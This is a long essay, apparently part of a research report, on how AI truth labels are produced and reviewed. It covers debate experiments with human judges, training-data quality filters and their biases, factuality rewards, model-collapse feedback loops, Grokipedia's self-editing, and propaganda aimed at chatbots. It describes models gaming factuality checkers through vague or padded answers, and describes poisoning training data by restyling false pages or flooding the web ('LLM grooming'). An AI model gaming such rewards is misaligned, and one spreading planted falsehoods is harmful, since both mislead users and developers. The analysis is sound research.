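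In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people arguments for both sides instead of a single explanation raised their accuracy from 35 to 56 percent when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent when the explanation was right. Since ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time, overall accuracy with both sides was about 69 percent, slightly worse than with a single explanation. One reason is that ChatGPT could argue well for a falsehood. It invented evidence when asked to defend the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, although he ranks fifth.

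Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) are more optimistic in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. People who saw arguments for and against an answer judged it correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those who saw only the argument in favour and 54 percent for those who saw no explanation. The researchers conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's raw reasoning also scored 60 percent, but they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Each group had 25 people who judged eight problems each, so differences this small are weak evidence.

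### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

In a debate, each side can also attack the other's arguments. Supporters of this method hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would let a person judge a dispute between AI systems that know more than the person does.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged a claim before and after three rounds of discussion. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and the participant could question both. In another 448, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side, so it argued for the wrong side about half the time.

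| | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. At the end, accuracy was higher with debate than with the single adviser, by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. The paper's summary presents these gaps as gains from debate, but the first is larger mainly because the adviser misled people with mainstream views, and the second could be due to chance. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate.

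About half of the people who began with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. Over all sessions, the published figures imply that people were right 84 percent of the time after hearing a correct adviser and 37 percent after hearing a wrong one. If people had responded in the same way to an adviser that was right about 70 percent of the time, they would therefore have been right about as often as they were with debate. Many current systems are more accurate than that, so an ordinary user might do better with a single good adviser than with debate. Debate is more attractive to an auditor, who can't assume that the adviser is right.

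*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with 507 people and a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser did not improve it. When the researchers combined several people's judgements by vote, accuracy rose from 43 to 63 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

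An accuracy of 58 percent is still close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most of the commercial AI judges did far better on the same material before reading any debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 percent before the debate to 90 percent after reading it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. The comparison puts people at a disadvantage because the researchers chose topics the participants would not know. But an operator who asks untrained reviewers to judge technical claims puts them in the same position.

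People's own confidence was more useful. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61 percent of judgements were right after the debate. People rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for about 28 percent of judgements, and 75 percent of those were right. An operator could use such ratings to decide which claims need an expert.

### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 verdicts, of which 50 are wrong, and perform like the participants in Irons and colleagues' study. Reviewers who read the whole article would catch about 37 of the 50 errors but also reject about 87 correct verdicts. If their decisions were final, errors would double to about 100. Reviewers who read an AI's explanation would catch about 20 errors and reject about 18 correct verdicts, so the total would hardly change. Errors would also be rarer than in the experiment, which might make reviewers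 less alert.

The reviewers who read the article are still useful if someone with more time or expertise rechecks the verdicts they object to. That person would have to examine only 124 verdicts instead of 1,000, and would find most of the errors.

A human reviewer can also give a second opinion whose errors differ from the AI's. Reviewers who read the AI's verdict and explanation first tend to repeat its mistakes, which removes much of this benefit. An operator can avoid this by asking for the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy.

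Review is close to a formality when the reviewer sees a recommendation with a fluent justification, has no easy access to the evidence and knows too little about the subject to object. Time pressure would make this worse. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, and people employed to review machine decisions may behave differently. Irons and colleagues expect that professionals who care about data quality may be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. But an employee who has approved thousands of correct verdicts has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

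An operator can test its reviewers by adding verdicts it knows are wrong to their normal work and counting how many they reject. A company that offers human review as a safeguard should publish that number, along with the number of correct verdicts its reviewers reject.

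## Studies of filters that select training data

Hardly anyone sees the decisions made by the filters that select a language model's training data, whereas readers and reviewers see at least some of the verdicts from chatbots and moderation systems. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a great deal of advertising, menu text and gibberish. Many filter it with a quality classifier, a small model whose scores determine which documents enter the training set.

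### How FineWeb-Edu chose its pages

Developers often treat their filters as trade secrets, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, published one in full. Working at the AI company Hugging Face, they cleaned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl to make FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads). They then selected a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, in four steps:

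1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, graded 460,000 random pages from one snapshot for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. The team trained a much smaller model to predict these grades, using 410,000 of the pages and holding back 50,000 as a test.
3. The small model scored all of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Grading everything with the large model would have cost far more.
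4. The team kept the pages whose score rounded to 3 or more. They contain 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the text.

Following its prompt, the large model awards points one at a time. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, and its third if it is coherent and "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The last two points depend on clear writing, focus and suitability for young pupils. None of the points depends on whether the page is true. The team focused the prompt on school-level knowledge so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The filter might therefore have rejected the bixonimania preprints as too technical but accepted a clear page explaining the invented disease to children.

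On the test pages, the small model scored 82 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of good pages found. The team treated Llama's grades as the correct answers, so this figure measures how well the small model imitates Llama, not how well Llama graded. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) cites an F1 of only 50 percent for the same classifier, apparently because that figure is an average over the individual grades, and predicting a page's exact grade is harder than placing it above or below the cut-off.

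The cut-off greatly affects the size of the dataset. With a minimum score of 2 instead of 3, FineWeb-Edu would keep 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Penedo and colleagues chose 3 after training small models on data filtered at different cut-offs and comparing their scores on standard tests. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 33 percent for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb. On ARC, a test of school science, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent. The method spread because of gains like these. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring data in a similar way and keeping only the top 50 percent and then the top 35 percent in later phases of training.

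### Quality scores and truth

The filter that Penedo and colleagues built can have the same effect as a truth label, though they didn't design it to judge truth. A model is more likely to learn a claim if the filter keeps the pages that make it and removes the pages that dispute it. Developers also choose filters by how many exam questions the resulting model answers correctly, which makes a high score look like a sign of reliable text. For school subjects it may well be one, since a page that resembles a textbook chapter on photosynthesis is probably more accurate than a random page that mentions the subject. It is a much less reliable sign for recent events, or for falsehoods written in the style of a textbook.

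Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether a quality filter scores reliable news higher than unreliable news. They rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, from its published description. The filter was trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. They scored 9,900 articles from news sources with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from sources with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. With samples this large, they would probably have noticed any big difference. However, the accuracy ratings apply to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets publish true stories too, so the test would understate a filter's ability to detect individual false stories. Still, a filter that only counts words and short phrases has no obvious way to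 detect them.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what filters of this type measure. The developer picks a small set of trusted documents and trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web text. If *T* is how common a document like this one is in the trusted set, and *W* is how common it is on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

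score = *T* / (*T* + *W*)

A page scores well if it is typical of the trusted set and unusual for the web, regardless of what it claims. The researchers found that models trained on the highest-scoring pages usually did better on exams but not necessarily at predicting the trusted documents. They concluded that "quality" here is close to similarity of style or subject, and that the filter helps mainly by removing bad text.

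A change of style alone can get a page past the filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7 percent of the pages went from rejected to accepted. The rewriting may have altered some of the content, and a clearer page arguably deserves a higher educational score. But the new style doesn't make a page any truer, and anyone who wants to plant a falsehood in training data can use the same method.

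Part of the problem comes from the large model. Master's students graded 100 pages by the same criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

Quality scores are also a poor substitute for measures of other properties, such as harmfulness. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes a quality filter that removed 45 percent of all sentences but only about 31 percent of those that other filters had classed as harmful. The harmful sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after filtering.

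Developers can explicitly ask a large model to grade pages for truth. The prompt behind the filter in *Gaperon* (2025) lists accuracy among the qualities to grade, along with clarity, grammar and depth. The large model can then compare a page with information it learned in training. The small model that learns to predict the grades is more limited. FineWeb-Edu's small model has 110 million parameters, compared with Llama's 70 billion, and reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. It may learn what inaccurate pages tend to look like, but it can't look up a date or detect a mistake at the end of a long article, which is beyond the text it reads.

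Checking each claim against evidence would be a real test of truth, but it is slow. VeriScore, an automatic checker that searches the web for evidence, can take several minutes per answer, according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). Even at one minute per page, checking a dataset of 365 million pages would take almost 700 years of computing. A developer could spread the work over thousands of machines, but it would be more sensible to check only pages on medicine or elections, where errors do more harm.

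### Whose writing the filters drop

C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from an April 2019 web snapshot, contains 365 million pages. One of its filters removes any page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, built the dataset with and without this filter and found that it removed about 30 million pages. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

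Dodge and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate the dialect of each page. The word list removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to their dialect. The speakers recognised features of the dialect in fewer than half of the pages, and in only 23 percent of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The 42 percent figure may therefore partly reflect how the word list treats pages about hip-hop.

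Deas and colleagues examined 12 datasets. A classifier identified 0.03 percent of the documents in FineWeb as African American English, compared with 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, a share about 97 percent lower. The researchers expected a low share in FineWeb-Edu because it consists of teaching material. But most of the 16 filters they tested were also more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American English, especially in texts from social media or song lyrics.

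Gururangan and colleagues studied the effects of wealth and location by running their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could link each school to census data. The filter gives each article a probability of being high quality. Other things being equal, schools in entirely rural counties scored about seven percentage points lower than schools in entirely urban ones, and scores rose by one point with each doubling of local house prices. These effects are modest, and all the measured factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

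The subject of an article mattered much more to the filter's score. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. In a separate test on 12,100 essays from an English exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did.

These preferences affect a model's accuracy when the rejected pages are the best evidence on a subject. A rural newspaper, for example, may have the only original reporting on a local dispute. If a filter drops that reporting and keeps a distant outlet's mistaken summary, the model learns the mistake from data that contains no correction.

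Filters designed for English can also determine which text in other languages is used to train a model. For the Arabic model *Tahakom*, its developers tried FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt, which was written for English pages, in both English and Arabic. They used the English version to grade 100,000 Arabic pages for educational value. The resulting filter produced the most accurate model of those they compared, so the choice was reasonable on that measure.

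Regions differ even more than dialects. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) estimates the region of pages in FineWeb and its multilingual successor from their web addresses, and finds that the amount of text on cultural topics varies between regions by a factor of more than 100. Some regions publish much less online, so filters may not be the main cause.

The evidence on political viewpoints is thin. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that remove toxic text and three guardrails, which are models that block harmful inputs and outputs. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate may be lower. The students gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason for keeping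 54 sentences, and political slant as a reason for removing 17. One of the 54 accused the Democrats of admitting foreigners to win votes. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the filters did. The audit doesn't measure how often filters drop the views of one party or another.

Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that one word list flagged 77 percent of those that mention transgender people and 49 percent of those that mention cisgender people. The list is clearly more sensitive to mentions of transgender people within that set, but the 77 percent rate does not apply to everything written about them.

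### Truth labels as rewards

Truth labels enter training more directly at a later stage. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training tries to maximise

average reward − *β* × (distance from the original model)

where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Developers who want fewer false statements can use an automatic factuality checker as the grader. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* does this with VeriScore. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards a model for correct final answers and also for each sentence of its reasoning that another language model judges the evidence to support. Ratings of Community Notes could serve as a reward in a similar way.

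A model can score higher on such a checker without becoming more truthful. Suppose it writes ten claims about Bob Marley and eight are right, for a score of 80 percent. If it writes only that Marley was a musician, it scores 100 percent, although its knowledge hasn't changed and the reader learns less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a reward from the checker alone may produce less detailed or less relevant answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the usual remedy, adding rewards for detail and relevance to discourage very short replies. But a model can then add detail by padding its answers with obvious truths, as Evans and colleagues foresaw.

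*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for both the share of an answer's claims that are true and the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. To avoid slow web searches, it uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a second model that scores truthfulness. Tying the reward to knowledge already in the original model discourages guessing, but it also makes a reward unlikely for a fact that the model never learned, perhaps because a quality filter dropped the pages about it.

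A checker's random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but the model learns the mistakes that the checker makes consistently. If the checker's searches kept returning the hoax preprints, it would reward the model for describing bixonimania as real. The developer would see the score rise and have no reason to suspect a problem. Using a model as the grader also adds bias, because Goel and colleagues found that such judges prefer answers from models that resemble them. An auditor should therefore test the finished model on questions whose answers people have checked, not with the grader that trained it.

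### xAI's plan to correct its training data

A filter keeps or drops a page without changing its text. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a plan to go further with Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. A new version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*. Musk also asked users of X to submit what he called "divisive facts", meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage" (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*).

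Musk's complaint about garbage in training data had some merit, since filters like FineWeb-Edu's do not check for factual errors. Rewriting the data could also save the good parts of a page that a filter would drop whole. But one model would then decide whether each statement is true, and even a very accurate model can add more errors than it fixes when most statements are already true. Suppose 2 percent of a million statements are false. A model that corrects 90 percent of the false statements and makes 2 percent of the true ones false would fix 18,000 errors and introduce 19,600, leaving 21,600 false statements instead of 20,000.

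The new errors would also be harder to find, because they would match the model's own answers and the training set would no longer contain the original wording. xAI could limit the damage by changing only statements that independent sources contradict, and by publishing a random sample of originals beside their rewritten versions.

Musk's announcement is evidence of what he intended, but an outsider would have to see the training data to find out whether xAI carried out the plan. The company later launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, but its articles do not show which text xAI used to train its models.

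### What authors and auditors can find out

The author of a rejected page gets no notice, because the filter works on an archived copy. Developers of commercial models do not normally publish a list of the pages they dropped, so the author can't check whether a page was dropped, and there is nobody to appeal to. Dodge and colleagues recommend giving people a place to report problems with a dataset, and set one up for C4. A report there might improve a later version of the dataset, but it does not change models already trained on the old one.

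Few authors would appeal a filter's rejection of their page, because one page among hundreds of millions hardly affects what a model learns, and some would prefer AI companies left their work out. The harm comes when a filter drops most pages of a certain kind, such as patients' accounts of a rare illness, and no single author can see that pattern. Complaints therefore reveal even less here than on social networks, so an auditor has to compare samples of kept and rejected pages.

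Because the datasets are open, anyone can compare FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu to see which pages the filter rejected. Penedo and colleagues also released Llama's grades and the classifier itself. An auditor could write pairs of pages that are identical except for one false statement and check whether the classifier scores them differently, though it probably would not. Results from open datasets are only a rough guide to commercial models, whose developers may filter differently. Even Meta, which lets anyone download Llama 3, did not release its training data.

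The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a form that it calls a "common minimal baseline". Providers use it to describe their public datasets, private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that they give less detail for licensed material.

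*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that the form's questions about processing concern legal limits on data mining and the removal of illegal content. A provider could apparently complete the form without explaining how its quality filter works or what the filter rejected. This suits the law's main purpose of helping people enforce rights such as copyright, since a copyright holder mostly needs to know what data was used. The form is less useful for checking whether evidence was lost, which requires knowing what was left out.

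Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models by then. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish them until 2 August 2026, so providers risked little by delaying at the time of the search.

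## How wrong labels return in later models

A training filter's mistake can outlast the model that first learned from it. People publish what the model writes, another developer collects those pages, and a similar filter scores them. In this feedback loop, one system's labels shape the data that later systems learn from.

### Five rounds with the same filter

Suppose half of all pages on a subject make a true claim and the other half make a false claim that contradicts it. A filter keeps 70 percent of the pages with the true claim and 90 percent of those with the false one, perhaps because the false pages read more like a textbook. A model trained on the remaining pages generates the next round of text, repeating the two claims in the same proportions as in its training data. The same filter then scores the new text, and another model is trained on what it keeps.

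Out of 100 pages, the filter keeps 35 true ones and 45 false ones, so the true claim's share falls to 44 percent in the first round. Every further round multiplies the odds of the true claim, meaning true pages divided by false ones, by 7/9. After five rounds the odds are

(7/9)⁵ ≈ 0.28

or about 28 true pages for every 100 false ones, which is a share of 22 percent. The decline is slower, and eventually stops, if part of each round's text comes from the original pages without passing through the filter.

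| What each model learns from | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model text only | 50% | 44% | 38% | 32% | 27% | 22% | 0% |
| One-tenth original text | 50% | 44% | 39% | 35% | 32% | 29% | 19% |
| Half original text | 50% | 47% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 44% | 44% |

When half the text comes from the original pages, the true claim's share settles near 44 percent. That is the average of its 50 percent share in the original pages and its 38 percent share in the model-written half after filtering. The true claim doesn't disappear, but the false one permanently remains more common.

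The calculation assumes that the filter never changes and never scores the original pages, that each model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, and that nobody publishes new evidence or corrects an old page. The assumption about original pages is generous, since Penedo and colleagues, for example, ran one filter over all 96 of their web snapshots, old and new. If the filter also scores the original pages, the half-and-half mixture settles at about 38 percent.

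A model that always states the more common claim would do far more damage. After one round, the rival claim leads by 56 to 44, so such a model would never write the true claim again. New reporting or a better filter would favor the true claim. If the filter kept 90 percent of the true pages and 70 percent of the false ones, the true claim would make up 78 percent of the text after five rounds.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

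A model can lose facts even when nobody filters its text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the main reason with a die. Ten rolls include no 2 about 16 percent of the time. If somebody then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never show a 2 again. Rare claims are the most likely to be lost, because a sample of a model's text will probably miss them.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the decline in models trained on earlier models' output. The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this up to a ninth generation. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts real text, was 34 after training on the real articles and 20 to 28 points higher after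 training on generated ones. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each round, the models got only slightly worse.

The harsher version of this experiment throws away all the earlier data in every round, which developers don't do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small models on simple children's stories, either replacing the data each round or adding to it. Error rose from round to round when they replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they kept everything. Their mathematical version, with much simpler models, suggests why. When data accumulates, the newest text is only 1/*n* of the total by round *n*, so its squared error has a weight of 1/*n*², and the sum 1 + 1/4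 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit.

Keeping all the earlier data has limits. In a test with pictures of faces, models trained this way still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but apparently stopped producing glasses and accessories. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard technical assumptions, and constructs artificial cases without those assumptions in which collapse comes very quickly.

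Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They gave more weight to results from set-ups that resemble practice, where datasets grow, filters improve and AI text accumulates alongside human text. They concluded that a catastrophic collapse is unlikely but that models will lose some rare material, and that nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the review is not independent of it, but the objection to experiments that delete all the old data is hard to dispute.

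However, accumulating data does not correct for a biased filter. Suppose the original pages in the five-round example stay in the training data and each round adds an equal amount of filtered model text. The true claim's share falls to 41 percent after five rounds and keeps falling, though more and more slowly. The models would still write fluent text and do well on general tests, so this would not count as collapse under most definitions.

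### When someone selects the text

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied loops in which somebody chooses among a model's outputs, as when an image generator offers four pictures and the user keeps one. In the simplest case, the rule for each kind of output is

new share = old share × (selector's preference for it / average preference)

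The five-round example uses preferences of 0.7 and 0.9. Researchers proved that a model trained only on selected outputs eventually produces whatever the selector likes most. Adding real data in every round can limit the drift, but the model still moves towards what the selector prefers.

They also showed that a preference can arise without anyone intending it. An image model produced 50,000 pictures of ten kinds of object per round, and the selection favoured pictures that a classifier was confident about. Nobody designed the classifier to prefer any kind, but it was more confident about some than others, so the mix grew more uneven with each round. When two-thirds of the training pictures were real, the mix stayed roughly even. A filter that favours claims it is confident about could similarly shrink a model's coverage of unfamiliar subjects. X's note-writing model, which is trained on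 people's ratings of notes, is also part of a loop with a selector.

The result closest to truth-labelling comes from Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. Their verifier accepts or rejects each generated example according to its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs. In a simple statistical model, the verifier helps at first because it throws out the wildest errors. Over many rounds, however, the trained model converges on what the verifier believes. Apart from random noise, the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each time:

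distance after *k* rounds ≤ *ρ*ᵏ × starting distance, with *ρ* below 1

The model approaches the truth if the verifier is right, but it also learns any bias the verifier has, and a stricter verifier only makes it learn that bias sooner. The researchers saw a similar pattern with handwritten digits. A model that started from 500 real images improved greatly over 40 rounds with a strong verifier, but with weaker verifiers the gains soon stopped or reversed. An auditor who tested such a system only in its early rounds would see it improving and might approve the verifier.

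Several newer results make the loop look harder to control:

- *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that training a model on its own answers barely changes its accuracy but makes it steadily more overconfident, and that mixing in reference data does not solve this. An audit that counts only wrong answers would miss the change.
- Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, allow users' tastes to shift towards what the model shows them. Whichever output starts with an advantage then comes to dominate, unless enough reference data enters each round.
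- In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers tampered with the preference labels on 20 percent of the compared pairs. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

Commercial training probably most resembles the mixed loops, with growing amounts of both real and generated text and a filter applied to all of it. But these experiments used small models, simple images or pure mathematics, and none followed a false claim through successive generations of commercial models, so they show the direction of the drift much more reliably than its size.

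### AI text on the web and in search results

The web contains plenty of AI-generated text that could feed such a loop. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for detection errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

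AI text was least common on the sites that other important sites link to, at 11.6 percent, and most common on the least connected sites, at 27.5 percent. A developer who favours well-connected sites would collect less AI text, but would also miss small organisations and local sites.

These figures describe the web before developers filter it. Quality filters may remove much of the AI text, or they may select for it, since Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that an AI rewrite in Wikipedia's style raised a page's score. AI text also isn't necessarily wrong. For example, a dog-walking service that uses a chatbot to polish its opening hours misleads no one. The 24 percent therefore shows how much a model's errors could spread, but doesn't measure how many have spread already.

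False claims can also return without any training, when a chatbot searches the web and finds a page that another chatbot wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detector classed about 16 percent of the cited sources as AI-generated. This figure is rough because it relies on a single detector and all the questions were in English.

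Some retrievers, the programs that find pages for a chatbot to read, rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced this finding and looked for its cause. They mixed human-written passages with versions rewritten by Meta's Llama 2 and checked which version each retriever ranked first.

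Before training on MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions and answers, the retriever Contriever ranked a relevant human-written passage first for 27.7 percent of 300 scientific claims and a relevant AI-written one first for 22.7 percent. After the training, it ranked human passages first for 24 percent of the claims and AI passages first for 31 percent. Other retrievers also favoured AI text after this training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that the training examples teach retrievers to treat surface features of the text as signs of relevance.

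Since this bias isn't inherent, developers can test for it and choose other training data. Commercial search engines also use many signals besides the text. But where the bias exists, it gives one version of a page a better chance of being read and copied, as the filter does in the five-round example.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia uses one model, Grok, to write, check and correct its articles. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026. The articles often carry the words "Fact-checked by Grok". Readers can't edit them, but they can suggest changes through a form, and Grok decides whether to accept them. PolitiFact reviewed a sample and found that where the wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new text lacked references, went beyond what its citations supported, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims.

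CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, found that by early 2026 Grok was proposing most of the edits and approving them itself. This is about the worst case of correlated errors, because a model reviewing its own work is likely to miss the mistakes it made while writing.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, noticed suggested edits that had waited more than six weeks, although Grok had previously decided most suggestions within minutes. They examined 34,519 pages and found no decisions from the previous three months, with 13,002 suggestions in the queue. Before reviews stopped, Grokipedia had accepted 76.5 percent of factual corrections. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and weeks later its Grokipedia article still did not say so.

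To find out whether Grok was changing articles without recording it, DiResta and Robertson compared copies of about 480 pages that the Internet Archive had saved before and after 24 April. The main text had not changed in any of them. They do not know whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project.

The public record of edits was also unreliable. A mass rewrite in March apparently broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and many earlier decisions in the log then changed from "approved" to "rejected". Nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. An acceptance rate calculated from the current log would therefore be wrong.

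Errors in Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it. The marketing-data company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. The count doesn't show how many of the cited articles were wrong. After April, a person with a false Grokipedia biography had no working way to correct it, but another company's chatbot could still cite it.

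### Whether propaganda pages change chatbots' answers

Some people may be trying to start a loop on purpose. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder reported that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is odd for such a large operation. Researchers suspect the sites are aimed at AI systems. They call the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing so many copies of a falsehood that models learn it in training or find it when they search.

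In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in 33 percent of their answers. NewsGuard took this as evidence that grooming could work.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagree. From Manchester and Bern, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The researchers blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else is available. When they asked about one of NewsGuard's stories, the claim that Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, they recorded no references to Pravda sites.

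The two tests used different questions, chatbots and dates, so the gap between 33 and 5 percent doesn't prove that either is wrong. Both were small, and neither sampled the questions people ordinarily ask. The data-void explanation fits the chatbots' use of search well, since a system that finds several good fact-checks is less likely to cite an obscure copy of Russian state media. But gaps and manipulation shouldn't be contrasted so sharply, because propagandists can look for gaps and fill them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this.

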